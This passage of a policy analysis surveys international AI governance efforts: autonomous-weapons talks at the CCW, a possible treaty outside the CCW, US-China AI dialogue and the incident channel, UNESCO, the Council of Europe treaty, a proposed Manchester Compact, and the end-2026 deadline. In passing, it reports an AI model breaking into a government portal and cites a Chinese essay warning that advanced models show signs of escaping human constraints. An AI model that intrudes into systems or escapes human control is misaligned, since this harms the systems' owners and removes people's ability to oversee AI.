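Most of the governments at the conference replied that these laws were not designed for automated targeting. The rules assume that the commander who judges whether an attack is proportionate has some idea of the target and its surroundings. If a drone picks its own target an hour after launch, the commander may not know what it will hit or who will be standing nearby. War crimes also generally require intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor may be unable to convict anyone if the drone's software mistakes a farmer carrying a tool for a soldier.

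Existing law therefore covers many of the worst uses but leaves unclear how much a human has to know and decide. Governments that think the law already requires human control should lose little by writing that into a treaty, so their reluctance suggests they want to keep some weapons the treaty would forbid. They could reply that the proposed rules would change the law, not just clarify it. The ICRC, for example, wants to ban all autonomous weapons designed to target people, including ones that might comply with existing law. Interpreting existing law will not resolve this part of the dispute, because it is about what the law should be.

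Governments that support a ban may also define the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. In earlier CCW sessions, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human involvement throughout their operation, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a drone that could be shut off after launch, however it chose its targets.

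A binding protocol might not include inspections either, since the CCW has no inspectorate.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters of a ban don't have to wait for consensus. In 1996, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on only limited restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban, which they finished the next year. After a 2006 CCW conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway started a similar process, and more than a hundred states adopted a ban in 2008.

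Another route is the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the text by a vote a few days later. The experts' draft on autonomous weapons could also be put to a vote there, so supporters have a reason to work on it even if they expect a state to block it in 2028. In December 2024, 166 states voted for an Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. But that resolution only called for consultations, so it was much easier to support than a ban.

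The main drawback is that the states most likely to build and use the weapons would not take part. Members would give up weapons that a more powerful neighbour kept, which is why five countries near Russia left the landmine treaty. Members also could not threaten to retaliate in kind, because they would have to leave the treaty before responding to an autonomous attack with autonomous weapons. And they would have no right to inspect the arsenals that worry them most.

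Such a treaty could still influence states that don't join by making the weapons disreputable. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But the United States kept its stockpile, and in 2023 it sent some to Ukraine when ordinary artillery shells ran short. Stigma affected production while demand was low but did little once the weapons seemed necessary. It would probably do even less to limit autonomous drones, which many armies want now.

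A treaty outside the CCW is therefore a reasonable second choice. It would give the prohibition a legal definition and bind companies in the member states, including some companies that make components for other countries' weapons. It would not be a global red line in practice unless at least some of the military powers later joined.

### The United States and China

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it harder for either to deny later. It amounts to a ban on one narrow use of AI, but it has no inspections or penalties. It also leaves much room for AI in the steps before the decision. For example, a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning is formally in control but may have no way to check the warning.

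The two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these did not become regular meetings. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that China had given no time frame and that the United States had not issued a similar statement. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Attaching AI to the trade talks gives officials a regular occasion to meet, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their work on safety.

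Expectations for Xi's visit to Washington later that month were low. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another exchange in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

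The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese announcement calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the governments are discussing the far more capable systems that MIRI wants to ban. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The difference hardly matters in an announcement, but if two governments used different words for what a treaty banned, each could claim to be complying.

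Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese ministry's website, as OpenAI's did to an Australian government portal, Beijing could mistake an accident for an attack. A quick call from Washington might prevent a crisis, but neither government has said that such a case would require one. Christopher LaRoche, whose Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria a technical event could still be misread in this way.

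A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government can use the channel without disclosing anything it wants to hide, so the channel is more useful for limiting the damage from accidents than for checking compliance.

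On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the plans did not list these subjects, EconoTimes reports, and a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for this exchange. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments' accounts of the meeting do not make clear whether officials also held a separate session or the leaders' conversation replaced it.

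The results of the US-China summit are also unclear. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, describing a pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations, according to AsiaOne.

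The Chinese account does not mention an agreement on military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's appeal rather than an agreement between the two leaders. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is firmer in this respect. If China deployed an autonomous system for a large operation, it could say that it had never made the promise Bessent described.

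Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the United States helped block the treaty mandate in Geneva. The positions are consistent if the administration will promise human involvement but will not let other states define or enforce it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A published text that both governments recognised would be an improvement, even without inspections.

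### Agreements and proposals in wider forums

In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", one of the clearest prohibitions that so many governments have accepted. But UNESCO recommendations do not bind states, and governments that ignore this one face no penalty. Members report on their own progress, partly by filling in a questionnaire about how ready they are to apply it. China, which has one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, adopted the recommendation. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 but has announced that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

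**The Council of Europe**, which is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself bans no uses, so a government can comply fully without forbidding any. Parties report to a joint conference, and they do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

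The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Dialogue's first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, led to a proposal to link existing initiatives but did not adopt a prohibition or a means of enforcement. The panel can tell governments what the evidence shows, which may eventually help them define a red line, but it cannot inspect developers.

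The Dialogue's main advantage is that every state can take part, including the many that have no say in talks between Washington and Beijing. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether those talks would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States rejects global governance of AI, so the two leading powers disagree about where to negotiate as well as what to negotiate. It is also easy for China to favor the UN while American opposition makes a strong agreement there unlikely.

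**The Manchester Compact.** On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

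The plan is more promising than a general appeal because it includes independent checks, which most other official initiatives leave out. But Britain still has to persuade the other G20 members, including the United States, China and Russia. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The plan's four subjects do not include penalties. The principle that humans must keep control would also have to be defined before anyone could check compliance. If it only required a company to have a person nominally in charge, every developer would already comply, while a strict version might forbid letting AI do most of the work of building its successor.

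Britain's earlier efforts are a mixed precedent. It hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the next summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out thresholds at which AI's risks would become severe, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. They had not agreed on any by then, and in Paris Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will therefore be asking other countries to accept independent checks before it has its own dedicated AI law, which may weaken its case.

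In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

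The essay does not commit China to anything, so there is nothing to check or enforce. But the case for cooperation depends partly on whether Chinese leaders see losing control of AI as a danger to themselves, and the essay is useful evidence that they do. Qiushi would probably not print such a warning if the leadership considered it absurd, and Xi made a milder version of the same point in Shenzhen. A sceptical American official could answer that the journal also serves China's diplomacy, and that China is behind in advanced chips and would gain if talk of shared danger slowed the country in the lead. A Chinese offer to let foreign experts test its leading models would be much stronger evidence.

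### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call asked for an international agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The table compares that request with what governments have agreed or proposed.

| Agreement or proposal | Prohibition | Outside check | Consequence for a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW decision, November 2026 | None yet; experts have until the end of 2028 to draft a text | None | None |
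| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use them | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | None | None; each side decides what to report | None |
| Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent describes it | No autonomous AI in "major" military actions | None | None |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Social scoring and mass surveillance | None; governments report on themselves | None |
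| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | None; parties must consider whether they need bans | Reports to a conference of the parties | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | None | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Humans must keep control, in terms still to be negotiated | Independent checks | None announced |

Governments have not reached the kind of agreement the signatories wanted, and with less than four weeks until the deadline, they do not have time to negotiate one. They also have not started talks on a general set of red lines, which was the organisers' more modest hope. Leaders have one more chance to announce something at the Miami summit, but its host, Trump, opposes international regulation of AI.

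The CCW decision comes closest to what the organisers hoped for, because it instructs experts to write a text. If the experts finish on time, governments will have a draft two years after the campaign's deadline. It will cover one of the campaign's ten red lines, and governments will then have to decide whether to make it binding.
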